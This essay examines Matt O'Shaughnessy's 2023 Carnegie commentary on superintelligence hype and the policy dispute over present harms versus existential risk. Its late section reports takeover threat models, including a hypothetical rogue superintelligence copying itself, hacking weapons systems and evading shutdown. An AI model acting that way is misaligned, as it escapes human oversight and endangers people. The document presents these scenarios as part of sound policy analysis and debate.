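# "How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray": Carnegie's 2023 commentary and the dispute it joined

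## The commentary and the policy debate of 2023

*How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* is a commentary by Matt O'Shaughnessy that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, published on 14 September 2023. O'Shaughnessy argues that claims that superintelligent AI is imminent rest on uncertain assumptions and are a poor guide for policy. He thinks governments would do better to work on what he calls the "evolutionary" problems of AI, those that continue older disputes over the use of mathematics and data in public life. He warns that preoccupation with superintelligence could draw effort away from these problems, lend support to costly measures and shut people out of the debate.

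O'Shaughnessy came to policy from engineering, with a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering from Georgia Tech. His technical research covered causal inference and ways to explain "black-box" machine learning systems, according to the Carnegie Endowment's page *Matt O'Shaughnessy*. His CV dates his Carnegie visiting fellowship from July 2022. It also lists a 2020 article on machine learning and disinformation and his role as vice chair of the AI policy committee at IEEE-USA, an American engineers' association. He later became an AI policy fellow in the US State Department's Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights, and Labor, according to the OECD's page *Matthew O'Shaughnessy*. Carnegie takes no institutional positions on public policy, so the views in the commentary are his own.

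Superintelligence, the word in his title, means a hypothetical AI that surpasses human abilities in virtually all domains. Writers often treat artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do about as wide a range of tasks as a human, as the step before it. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or beyond the most capable yet released. GPT-4 was one in the spring of 2023, but calling it a frontier model did not imply that it was anywhere near superintelligence. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, unrecoverable collapse. Present harms come from AI already in use, and include biased decisions, loss of privacy, disinformation and lost income.

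Superintelligence and existential risk are distinct, though people in the 2023 debate often conflated them. A model well short of superintelligence might help someone make a biological weapon, and a superintelligence might be harmless. This distinction matters when reading O'Shaughnessy, who writes about superintelligence throughout and never uses the words "existential" or "extinction".

### From the pause letter to the Bletchley Park summit

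OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March 2023. About a week later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. By 29 March, when the press began covering the letter, more than 1,100 people had signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. The number of signatories later reached 31,810.

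Press coverage emphasised the letter's more dramatic lines, about "nonhuman minds" that might replace humanity and the loss of control of civilisation. The same paragraph also includes questions about propaganda and the automation of jobs. Most of the letter's remedies would apply to systems of any strength: independent audits, watermarks for synthetic content, liability for harm caused by AI, and new regulators. The labs did not pause, and the technology news site The Decoder later judged that the letter had no effect on the industry's pace. In September 2025 the institute went further with a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The statement has drawn 134,015 signatures.

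On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit in San Francisco, released the second text of 2023, a single sentence of 22 words. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, signed it. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. The sentence contains no date, no probability, no account of how extinction might come about and no proposal for what to do. The centre kept it brief deliberately, explaining in the preamble to the *Statement on AI Risk* that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to open up discussion and show how many experts shared the worry.

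By then heads of government had taken up the subject. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the chief executives of the same three companies on 24 May, and O'Shaughnessy writes that Sunak afterwards referred to the threat of "superintelligent" AI. The UK Government's account, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), does not use that word, but it records a discussion of risks ranging from disinformation and national security to "existential threats". A week later, in his *Commencement Address at the United States Air Force Academy* (2023), President Biden told the cadets that he had met eight leading AI scientists in the Oval Office and that "some are very worried that AI can actually overtake human thinking and planning." In the same speech he applied the phrase "existential threat" to climate change rather than AI. O'Shaughnessy adds that superintelligence came up in congressional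 hearings over these months, where Sam Altman of OpenAI was the best-known witness.

On 18 July the UN Security Council held its first debate on AI (*9381st meeting*, 2023). Secretary-General António Guterres noted that the creators of generative AI had themselves warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks", but he gave far more of his speech to terrorism, surveillance, disinformation and autonomous weapons. He recommended an approach that would deal with existing challenges while building the capacity to respond to future ones. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke about misuse and unpredictability and asked governments to learn to test AI systems. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences raised superintelligence directly and, according to Glenn's summary in *UN Security Council meeting on Artificial Intelligence on July 18, 2023* (2023), called for near-term and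 long-term strategies to prevent human extinction from it.

These records support O'Shaughnessy's observation that the idea was gaining ground among leaders, though they used the word itself less often than the commentary might suggest, and usually alongside a longer list of more immediate dangers. The clearest use by a head of government came after the commentary was published. On 26 October, a week before Britain hosted a global AI summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak gave the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), in which he warned mainly about weapons, terrorism, cyber-attacks and fraud. He then described, as the most unlikely and extreme case, a loss of human control to what people sometimes call "super intelligence". The Herald reported that he also told the public this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now".

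In September, O'Shaughnessy noted that the British government had centred its plans for that summit on "safety", which he called a broad term often associated with fears of superintelligence, rather than on democracy, privacy, labour or human rights. He was interpreting a word whose meaning was disputed. In *Views on AI aren't binary* (2024), which maps the quarrels of this period, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas object to reserving "safety" for extinction risk, since a biased police algorithm is also a matter of safety for the people it affects.

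### Who disagreed with whom

The pause letter angered researchers whose work it cited. Its first note cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and a fourth author. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote on Twitter that the harms had "never been about 'too powerful A.I.'", as Fortune (2023) reported. In the Reuters article *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell complained that nobody could tell what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and said that "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." In a joint reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, the four blamed the harm on the people and corporations who deploy automated systems, and called for regulation to focus on transparency, accountability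 and preventing exploitative labour practices.

Their complaint, which can be called the distraction argument, became the standard objection to the extinction warnings. The argument is that attention to existential risk or superintelligence reduces attention to present harms. The journal Nature made it in a June editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors concluded that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and asked for serious discussion of actual risks instead. Bender and Alex Hanna, research director at the institute that Gebru founded, made the fullest case in August in a Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They list wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, wage theft by management software and deepfake pornography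 as the real threat. They also deny that language models understand or reason at all, and they regard talk of extinction as a manoeuvre by companies to steer regulators towards imaginary scenarios. Bender has kept to this view. In May 2026 the university's Tech Policy Lab reported her telling the BBC that companies' alarms about their own products are part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power".

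A more sympathetic reader of the extinction statement could still doubt its urgency. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), which appeared on the website fast.ai the day after the statement, argues that if the signatories believe current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments. Since they had not done so, they presumably saw the threat as less pressing than a continuing pandemic or a war involving a nuclear power. This is a fair point against the chief executives, but it has less force against academics who expect the danger in ten or twenty years and think that institutions take about that long to build.

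Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Matthew Connelly, its director at the time, answered Nature in July with *Nature and the Machines* (2023). They wrote that the distraction argument seems to assume nobody can worry about two things at once. Their deeper objection is that in any hazardous activity, the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before one can safely ignore it. Hospitals test many healthy people with chest pain because sending home one patient with a failing heart is so much worse than wasting a blood test. Price and Connelly draw a comparison with commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident in ten million flights. They treat that rate as a crude upper limit on the risk anyone should accept from an AI that threatens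 the species. They claim only that Nature's editors could not have known the actual risk was low enough to dismiss, when some of the field's leading scientists thought otherwise, and they do not estimate that risk themselves.

This seems right to me as a reply to an editorial that dismissed the risk. It does less to settle O'Shaughnessy's question of how much of a government's limited time the risk should get.

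Others argued that both sets of problems should be addressed and that there was no need to choose between them. Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, who had helped draft the extinction statement and gather signatures for it, made this case in TIME in August. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) traces present and future harms to shared causes. One is that nobody knows how to build AI systems that reliably do what their designers intend. Their example is a health-care algorithm that used past spending as a stand-in for medical need and so discriminated against Black patients, on whom hospitals had historically spent less. The other cause is competitive pressure combined with weak accountability. Brauner and Chan expect the same faults to do far more damage in more capable systems, and they propose remedies for both present and future harms, such as independent audits and public oversight of computing power.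 They concede that the two kinds of work sometimes differ. For example, an audit that may catch both biased and dangerous models will not settle who gets paid when a company trains a model on an actor's face.

Others also supported addressing both present harms and future risks. Alondra Nelson, a former adviser in the Biden White House, shared a new statement on AI harms that Gebru had also signed. In doing so, she cited a working group of experts who agreed that present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" all needed urgent attention, according to VentureBeat. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, named misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks in the press release that announced the extinction statement. In October 2023, the Future of Life Institute joined the youth group Encode Justice in an open letter on licensing meant to address "Both Present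 Harms and Emerging Threats".

The two camps had more in common than the headlines suggested. Bristow and colleagues find that both distrusted technology companies, wanted strong regulation and backed many of the same proposals. In this account, they disagreed most about how likely AI was to escape human control. Those who put the chance near zero saw money and attention spent on that risk as diverted from other problems. The camps also differed in their values. One tended to count the interests of everyone, including future generations, while the other gave priority to people who already bear the heaviest burdens.

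### O'Shaughnessy's place in the dispute

O'Shaughnessy is among the more moderate critics who made the distraction argument. Like Bender and Hanna, he addresses policymakers, suspects the industry of believing its own marketing and treats civil rights as a central concern. He disagrees with them about the technology. They compare language models to Magic 8 Balls, the fortune-telling toys, whereas he calls the capabilities of current systems "incredible" and expects them to improve. He says nobody can prove or disprove that superintelligence will exist, and he allows that evidence for it may yet emerge. He also grants that policymakers could "in theory" deal with both kinds of risk, but he makes the practical objection that limited attention, resources and political capital often force a choice.

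O'Shaughnessy criticizes the claims of AI companies and the way leaders had begun to repeat them. He mentions neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement. His subject is narrower and easier to defend than a position on human extinction, but it doesn't cover much of what worried Guterres and Clark at the Security Council. Many of the dangers they raised, such as an AI that helps someone build a biological weapon, would not require superintelligence and are hard to describe as a continuation of old disputes about data and fairness. O'Shaughnessy says that leaders are not wrong to consider security issues, but he says little more about them.

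The commentary seems to have drawn no published reply, and there is no public record that it influenced a decision. Its author's later job at the State Department is not evidence that it did. The commentary is best read as a clear and unusually temperate example of a position many people held in 2023.

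## The case for putting known AI problems first

O'Shaughnessy argues that without proof either way, anyone who plans for superintelligence has to rely on assumptions and inferences. Policymakers often face this kind of problem, such as when they judge whether China will invade Taiwan. But he thinks they are far less equipped to judge claims about AI, which reach them through media and investors that reward hype over sober assessment. The companies' own language adds to the hype. OpenAI advertised future systems with "power beyond any technology yet created", and employees of Anthropic compared themselves to Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb.

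### The assumptions behind superintelligence claims

Much of the urgency in 2023 came from scaling, or improving AI systems by training them with more data and computing power. Scaling had produced language models that stunned even experts, and O'Shaughnessy considers further incremental gains "almost certain", but he doubts that those gains can be extrapolated to superintelligence. Many trends in machine learning have been short-lived, and nothing guarantees that this one will last. He cites Sam Altman's remark that OpenAI might not begin training its next model for "some time" as a sign that progress from data and computing power already depended on new technical breakthroughs.

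Scaling could also become impractical even if it still worked. Developers need huge amounts of text and may run out of good text online. To pay for computing power, companies had made deals with the largest cloud providers and even changed their business models, which let them spend hundreds of millions more dollars on training. He thinks they will struggle to keep this up, especially if investors lose enthusiasm for generative AI.

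Another assumption is that current methods can overcome their own flaws. These methods reproduce statistical relationships in very large datasets. The resulting systems made up basic facts, gave unreliable answers to simple questions and could not cope with unfamiliar events. O'Shaughnessy expects research to reduce these faults gradually, but he reports that many computer scientists think provably reliable systems will need a fundamentally new approach, and the search for one may fail however much money goes into it.

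The last assumption is that success on some tasks leads to general intelligence. A person who can pass a law exam can usually also run an errand, so a machine that passes the exam may seem close to doing everything else. O'Shaughnessy thinks the phrase "artificial intelligence" encourages this mistake by leading people to project human qualities onto algorithms. In 2023, generative models did startlingly well at creative work, while enormous investments in self-driving cars had yet to pay off. He expects emotional intelligence and leadership to be even harder because they require many social skills and quick adaptation to new circumstances. After President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he now preferred the term "super intelligence" for frontier AI, Sinha (2026) similarly argued in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that such terms distort people's understanding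 of computer systems and misdirect public concern.

The prediction that current methods will soon lead to superintelligence needs all of these assumptions to hold, so it is less likely to be true than any one of them. O'Shaughnessy gives no probabilities, but if there were three independent assumptions, each with a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true would be about 34%. The assumptions are probably not independent, since enough scaling might also fix the fabrication problem, and the combined chance would then be higher. Advances in the technology have since made some of his examples outdated, including self-driving cars, but his advice to governments depends on those examples less than one might expect.

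### Older disputes in a new form

O'Shaughnessy offers another view of AI, as the latest stage in a decades-long trend of mathematics and data playing a larger role in modern life. He supports this by pairing problems that seem new with older ones.

One pair concerns values. A company that trains a chatbot has to decide, deliberately or by default, how the chatbot will answer questions people disagree about. Social media companies had been making similar decisions for years, because their feed algorithms have to favour some kinds of post over others. Before ChatGPT existed, no one had settled who should make these choices or who should check them.

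Another pair concerns policing. Some police forces use AI to forecast where crime will occur, and he points out that this repeats the well-known flaws of earlier "predictive policing" software. The best known is a feedback loop. Police records show the crime that officers found, which depends partly on where they looked. If officers patrol one district heavily, they will record more crime there, and the forecast will send still more officers. A more powerful model trained on the same records can have the same flaw.

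His last example answers the objection that AI is becoming autonomous, which many people see as a real break with the past and a step towards superintelligence. He replies that humans have usually played a central part in even the most impressive cases. When the press credited AI with a scientific discovery, the ingenuity came from scientists who had recast an old problem in a form that AI could handle. He says much the same about productivity. AI helps people draft text, find information and analyse data, but so did word processors and search engines, and people decided how to use them.

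He does accept that some things are new, because errors and bias become harder to recognise and correct as algorithms grow more complex and opaque. His paper *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) examines five cases in which policymakers used explanations of how an algorithm works. Such explanations can help lawmakers write rules, people obtain redress and regulators exercise oversight, but he concludes that they often do little to solve the underlying harms.

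O'Shaughnessy's model is "evolutionary," but he still expects AI to be disruptive with or without superintelligence, and he thinks advances well short of it could widen inequality. The model's practical benefit is that governments can draw on existing laws, regulators and decades of argument about privacy, fairness and civil rights.

### Three questions for leaders

O'Shaughnessy warns that governments could devote "disproportionate" effort to hypothetical concerns. He suggests three questions leaders should ask to avoid this.

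The first question is whether concern about superintelligence diverts resources from known problems. It could do so because a legislature has limited time, staff and votes. It could also lead to rules that cover only future models, which would leave products already on sale untouched while still letting the government say it had acted on AI. Small differences in how laws define AI can have large effects, as O'Shaughnessy had written a year earlier in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI* (2022).

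O'Shaughnessy's main example is the set of voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated with leading AI developers in 2023. By his account, they applied only to "models that are overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", as companies such as OpenAI had lobbied for. He writes that the commitments did little to hold the companies responsible for the reliability and economic risks of the systems they were already bringing to market, even as many of them were laying off their "responsible AI" teams. He sees the same pattern in Altman's testimony to Congress. In his description, Altman proposed a licensing scheme that was "not for what these models are capable of today", won praise from both parties for candour, and dismissed questions about privacy and copyright.

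Salvaggio (2025) describes another kind of diversion in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*. People may put off a hard decision, hoping that AGI will solve the problem. He gives the example of experts who favour using even more energy now because they expect AGI to show how to deal with climate change.

The second question is whether poorly understood concerns are being used to justify policies with serious drawbacks. O'Shaughnessy discusses the US-led restrictions on China's access to advanced semiconductors. He thinks the Biden administration had so far carefully balanced the benefit of slowing China's technology against the risk of inflaming a conflict between great powers. An official who believed superintelligence was imminent might reasonably conclude that almost any restriction was justified, and so favour extreme measures. His other example is licensing, which would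 require developers to get government permission to train or release certain models. He has in mind proposals that would require a licence before training begins. Large companies could handle the burden, but open-source projects and small businesses would struggle to compete, and innovation would slow.

A little algebra explains why O'Shaughnessy is most worried about measures that deal only with superintelligence. Suppose a measure costs *C*, brings a benefit *B* if superintelligence arrives, which has probability *p*, and brings a benefit *E* on known problems whatever happens. It is worth adopting if *pB* + *E* is greater than *C*. An independent audit that catches both biased and dangerous models has a substantial *E*, and may be worthwhile even if *p* is zero. For a measure aimed only at superintelligence, *E* is zero, so whether to adopt it depends on *p*, which nobody knows. O'Shaughnessy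 doesn't put it this way, but this is the reasoning behind his claim that such measures are especially likely to bring "steep costs in exchange for minimal benefits."

The third question is whether concern about superintelligence excludes people from the debate. If controlling a future superintelligence seems urgent, AI becomes a matter of national security, and decisions move to bodies like the National Security Council and the G7, which tend to focus on great-power competition and the economic security of wealthy countries. Civil society groups, which have historically had the most expertise on AI and civil rights, have no seat there. Marginalised people and less powerful countries are often the first to lose their say. According to O'Shaughnessy, topics such as economic inclusion then get less attention, and the United States becomes less able to prevent a global patchwork of conflicting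 rules.

He also sees a risk at home. In 2023, actors worried that studios would train AI on their likenesses without paying them, and Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, warned of a "political backlash" like the one against globalisation if the government mishandled the disruption. A government that seemed more interested in superintelligence than in people's pay could further damage trust in public institutions. Salvaggio thinks the exclusion begins earlier, in research. Labour unions have had little input on AGI, although most people agree that its purpose is to transform labour, and students who think AGI is impossible or undesirable rarely choose to work on it.

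### What the argument requires

O'Shaughnessy makes a technical claim (superintelligence is speculative), a historical claim (AI continues an older trend) and a recommendation about priorities. A reader can accept the recommendation without accepting all his views on the technology. It assumes only that attention is limited, that whether and when superintelligence will arrive is deeply uncertain, and that known problems will matter in any case. It would still hold if, as he grants, superintelligence were possible and governments could in theory handle both kinds of risk.

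The three questions also differ in how much they depend on uncertainty. The worry about steep costs depends on it heavily, since a costly measure might be worth taking if the danger were certain and grave. The worry about exclusion hardly depends on it, because someone sure that superintelligence was five years away could still want unions and poorer countries to have a say in what happens.

O'Shaughnessy's version is more cautious than the usual distraction argument, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs from newspapers and blogs. The first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they call for self-regulation, allows companies to frame the debate around future risks, and leads politicians to write laws for future AI. The second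 is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harms of AI today. The argument therefore depends on the effects being real. O'Shaughnessy gives examples he considers real, but he presents diversion as a danger for leaders to check for. If they found that a particular policy diverted nothing, he would have no objection to it on those grounds.

Until there is evidence that superintelligence is "more than just science fiction", he wants leaders to protect work on issues that "remain urgent and important no matter how AI evolves". This puts the burden of proof on those who expect superintelligence, though he does not say what evidence would be enough.

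### "AI as Normal Technology"

In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published *AI as Normal Technology*, in which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a much fuller version of the evolutionary model. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so a "normal" technology can still be important. They present the idea as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation to treat AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control.

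Narayanan and Kapoor mainly add an explanation of why AI will change society slowly. They distinguish four stages that people often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which use spreads, sometimes with changes to laws and organisations. A sudden advance in methods does not remove the delays at the later stages.

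Electricity is their historical model. Factories gained little from it for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because the gains came only when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they organised and trained workers. Generative AI seemed to spread much faster, reaching 40% of American adults by August 2024, but most of them used it rarely, and it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

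Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether they will commit a crime. Most relied on statistical techniques that are decades old. A hospital tool from the company Epic shows why caution makes sense. It was supposed to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. The signals it was trained on included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which meant someone had already spotted the problem.

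Their position therefore depends less on the limits of the technology than O'Shaughnessy's does. He used self-driving cars as evidence that AI could do well at some tasks and badly at others. Narayanan and Kapoor use them to show that progress takes time even when the technology keeps improving, because developers had to test the cars safely at each stage before moving to harder conditions, which took over two decades. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they expect slow effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". They add that neither a new breakthrough nor a disappointing model should change anyone's confidence in their view.

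Narayanan and Kapoor also define "speculative", a word O'Shaughnessy uses freely. They call a risk speculative if the true risk may be zero and research could find out. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The real chance was either zero or 100%, and further measurements settled it. Narayanan and Kapoor also count a catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against the intentions of its developers or users, as a speculative risk. They exclude nuclear war because its uncertainty comes from how events will unfold, which more observation is unlikely to remove. For speculative risks, they advise spending money on reducing the uncertainty. They reject attempts to calculate policy from a probability of catastrophe, since there are no similar past events or precise models from which to estimate one.

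They favour resilience over nonproliferation. Resilience means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Nonproliferation means limiting who can have powerful AI, through licences, export controls or bans on releasing models for anyone to download. They think nonproliferation is hard to enforce, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and dangerous to rely on, because a single leak could defeat it. Many of the measures they prefer are "no regret" policies, which are useful whatever AI turns out to be, such as research on risks, protection for whistleblowers, early warning systems and more technical expertise in government. *E*, as used above, is enough on its own to justify them. They admit that the effects of some other measures depend on what AI turns out to be. Releasing models openly would spread power more widely if AI is normal,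 but it could make a superintelligence harder to control.

Kapoor and Narayanan also use resilience to deal with misuse, which O'Shaughnessy barely touches. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, so they would rely mainly on email filters, secure browsers and staff training. Slow adoption does not protect against misuse because, as Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, attackers do not have to wait for organisations to change. They argue that restrictions would gain only a few months, because openly available models are only that far behind the best ones, and that governments should use the time to help hospitals, schools and power grids find and fix weaknesses in their software. Against biological attacks, they recommend better screening of synthetic DNA orders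 and tracking of dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI. They are more relaxed than O'Shaughnessy about controls on chip exports, which they call a modest intervention, and they concede that resilience would be demanding for an American government that is not good at coordinating its own agencies.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say more than O'Shaughnessy about what could prove them wrong. They name recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development by automating AI research. In the 2025 guide, they concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves this, although they expect obstacles outside the laboratory to remain. In a conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" such a break occurs. By November 2026 the two had started a research organisation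 with Rishi Bommasani to look for early signs of recursive self-improvement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to go on improving quickly and call resilience "the most neglected component" of defence. In their first test of whether AI agents could carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. The researchers plan to repeat the test regularly with better models.

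## Whether superintelligence was too speculative to guide policy

O'Shaughnessy wanted leaders to set superintelligence aside until there was evidence for it. His opponents could accept that the evidence in 2023 was thin and still reject this advice, because they thought a severe enough danger deserves attention even if it is unlikely. Safeguards, and the institutions to run them, also take years to build, so a government that waits for clear evidence may have too little time left to act.

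In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) expands the reply to Nature that he wrote with Connelly. The title is his slogan for their principle that the worse a danger is, the less probable it needs to be to deserve attention. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the booster rockets, warned that the seals could fail in the cold. Thiokol's managers recommended a delay but gave way when NASA officials objected. The shuttle exploded, killing its crew of seven. The engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on, and estimates of the risk varied enormously. NASA's management aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100. Price concludes that rough expert judgement is often all there is, and that decision-makers have to use it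 because doing nothing is also a choice.

Price admits the comparison is imperfect. Thiokol's engineers had designed the part they warned about, whereas nobody has built AGI, and leading AI scientists disagree about its dangers. But NASA and Thiokol at least had people whose job was to decide, and AI had no equivalent. He also reverses O'Shaughnessy's burden of proof. Criminal courts put the burden on the prosecution because they regard convicting an innocent person as worse than acquitting a guilty one. By the same reasoning, he thinks the burden should fall on anyone who wants to set a catastrophic risk aside.

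Suppose, purely for illustration, that a catastrophe would do 1,000,000 units of damage and a safeguard would cut its probability by a tenth. If the probability is 1%, the safeguard lowers it by 0.1 percentage points and prevents 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 units of expected damage. If the probability is 0.01%, it prevents only 10 units. A safeguard that costs 100 units is worth buying at any probability above 0.1%. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, that threshold would fall to 0.01%.

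This weakens O'Shaughnessy's point that nobody knows how likely superintelligence is. A government that puts the probability of catastrophe between 1% and 20% can justify buying this safeguard without a better estimate. However, the result depends just as much on how well the safeguard works, which is hard to establish for a technology that does not exist yet. If it cut the probability by a thousandth instead of a tenth, the probability needed to justify it would rise from 0.1% to 10%. The government might also do more good by spending the 100 units on a known problem. Price's principle therefore supports cheap precautions much better than expensive ones.

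### Whether a warning would come in time

Even if the danger was real, policymakers might have time to wait. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that a rogue superintelligence would have to pass several "checkpoints" before it could wipe out humanity. It would depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so it would have reason to keep them alive until machines had taken over everything from mining to chip factories. That would take a long time because robotics was developing much more slowly than software, and people could intervene at each major step. They could also refuse to give AI control of weapons of mass destruction. Richards and colleagues wanted some research on the risk to continue but did not think it should be a global priority.

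They compare the demand for early action to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell is so bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the same logic could justify bombing data centres today. Price replies to a similar objection by saying that it matters only when the probabilities are tiny, and that the ones people claim for AI disaster are "very far from tiny". The argument for early action also does not need an infinite loss. If the loss is finite, as in the calculation above, a safeguard is not worth adopting when the probability is low enough.

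The two sides disagree more deeply about timing. If a safety inspectorate takes five years to set up, and work starts only when the first clear warning comes two years before the danger, the inspectorate will be three years late. Waiting is safe only if the warning comes early enough, people recognise it, and they can agree on what to do.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that this will happen. They argue that once a superintelligence exists, it could make money on financial markets, break into weapons systems through unknown software flaws and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. Their argument follows fairly directly from the definition of superintelligence, which also covers hacking and persuasion, so it will not convince someone who doubts that such a system is possible.

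Swoboda and colleagues are more convincing when they object to relying on an earlier checkpoint, the decision to build a superintelligence at all. Developers have often failed to predict what a new model could do, and they understand little about how models work inside. Competition gives companies a reason to play down danger. No leading lab joined the pause in 2023, when the economic benefits of generative AI were still limited, and Swoboda and colleagues see no good reason to expect more restraint when the stakes are higher. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the institute behind the pause letter, but nobody disputes that the labs ignored it.

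### O'Shaughnessy's technical assumptions in late 2026

O'Shaughnessy thought that progress from data and computing power would need new technical breakthroughs to continue. This was a good prediction, and a breakthrough soon came. Language models first learn to predict text, a stage called pretraining. They then go through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks and the training process strengthens whatever works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

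*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, lets readers see how much this second stage mattered. It discusses pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning (lower is better). The figures below are for OpenAI's models, as summarised in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The capability index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests.

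| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but still scores below both reasoning models. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and outside estimates of that number have typically been too high. This makes O'Shaughnessy's concern about ever-rising training costs less pressing, although Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

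Reasoning models were the kind of breakthrough he said was needed to continue the trend. He also said many computer scientists thought provably reliable systems would require a new paradigm. Reasoning models don't qualify as one, because they build on the same pretrained language models and nobody has proved them reliable.

Their gains may also slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post, discusses results from METR, a non-profit that estimates how long a task AI models can complete, measured by the time it takes a person. That length used to double every seven months, or roughly triple each year, but by early 2026 it was growing about tenfold a year. The post's median forecast is three years to AGI, but it also predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. There was little sign of a slowdown by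 20 November 2026, when METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also becoming harder to measure.

O'Shaughnessy's complaint that models fabricate facts is still partly true. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often models guess when they do not know an answer. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the firm reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. At that rate, a model that knew 70 answers out of 100 would guess wrongly on about 18 questions and admit ignorance on about 12. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), the firm reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The models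 ran at different effort settings, but the wide range suggests that developers have considerable control over how often their models guess.

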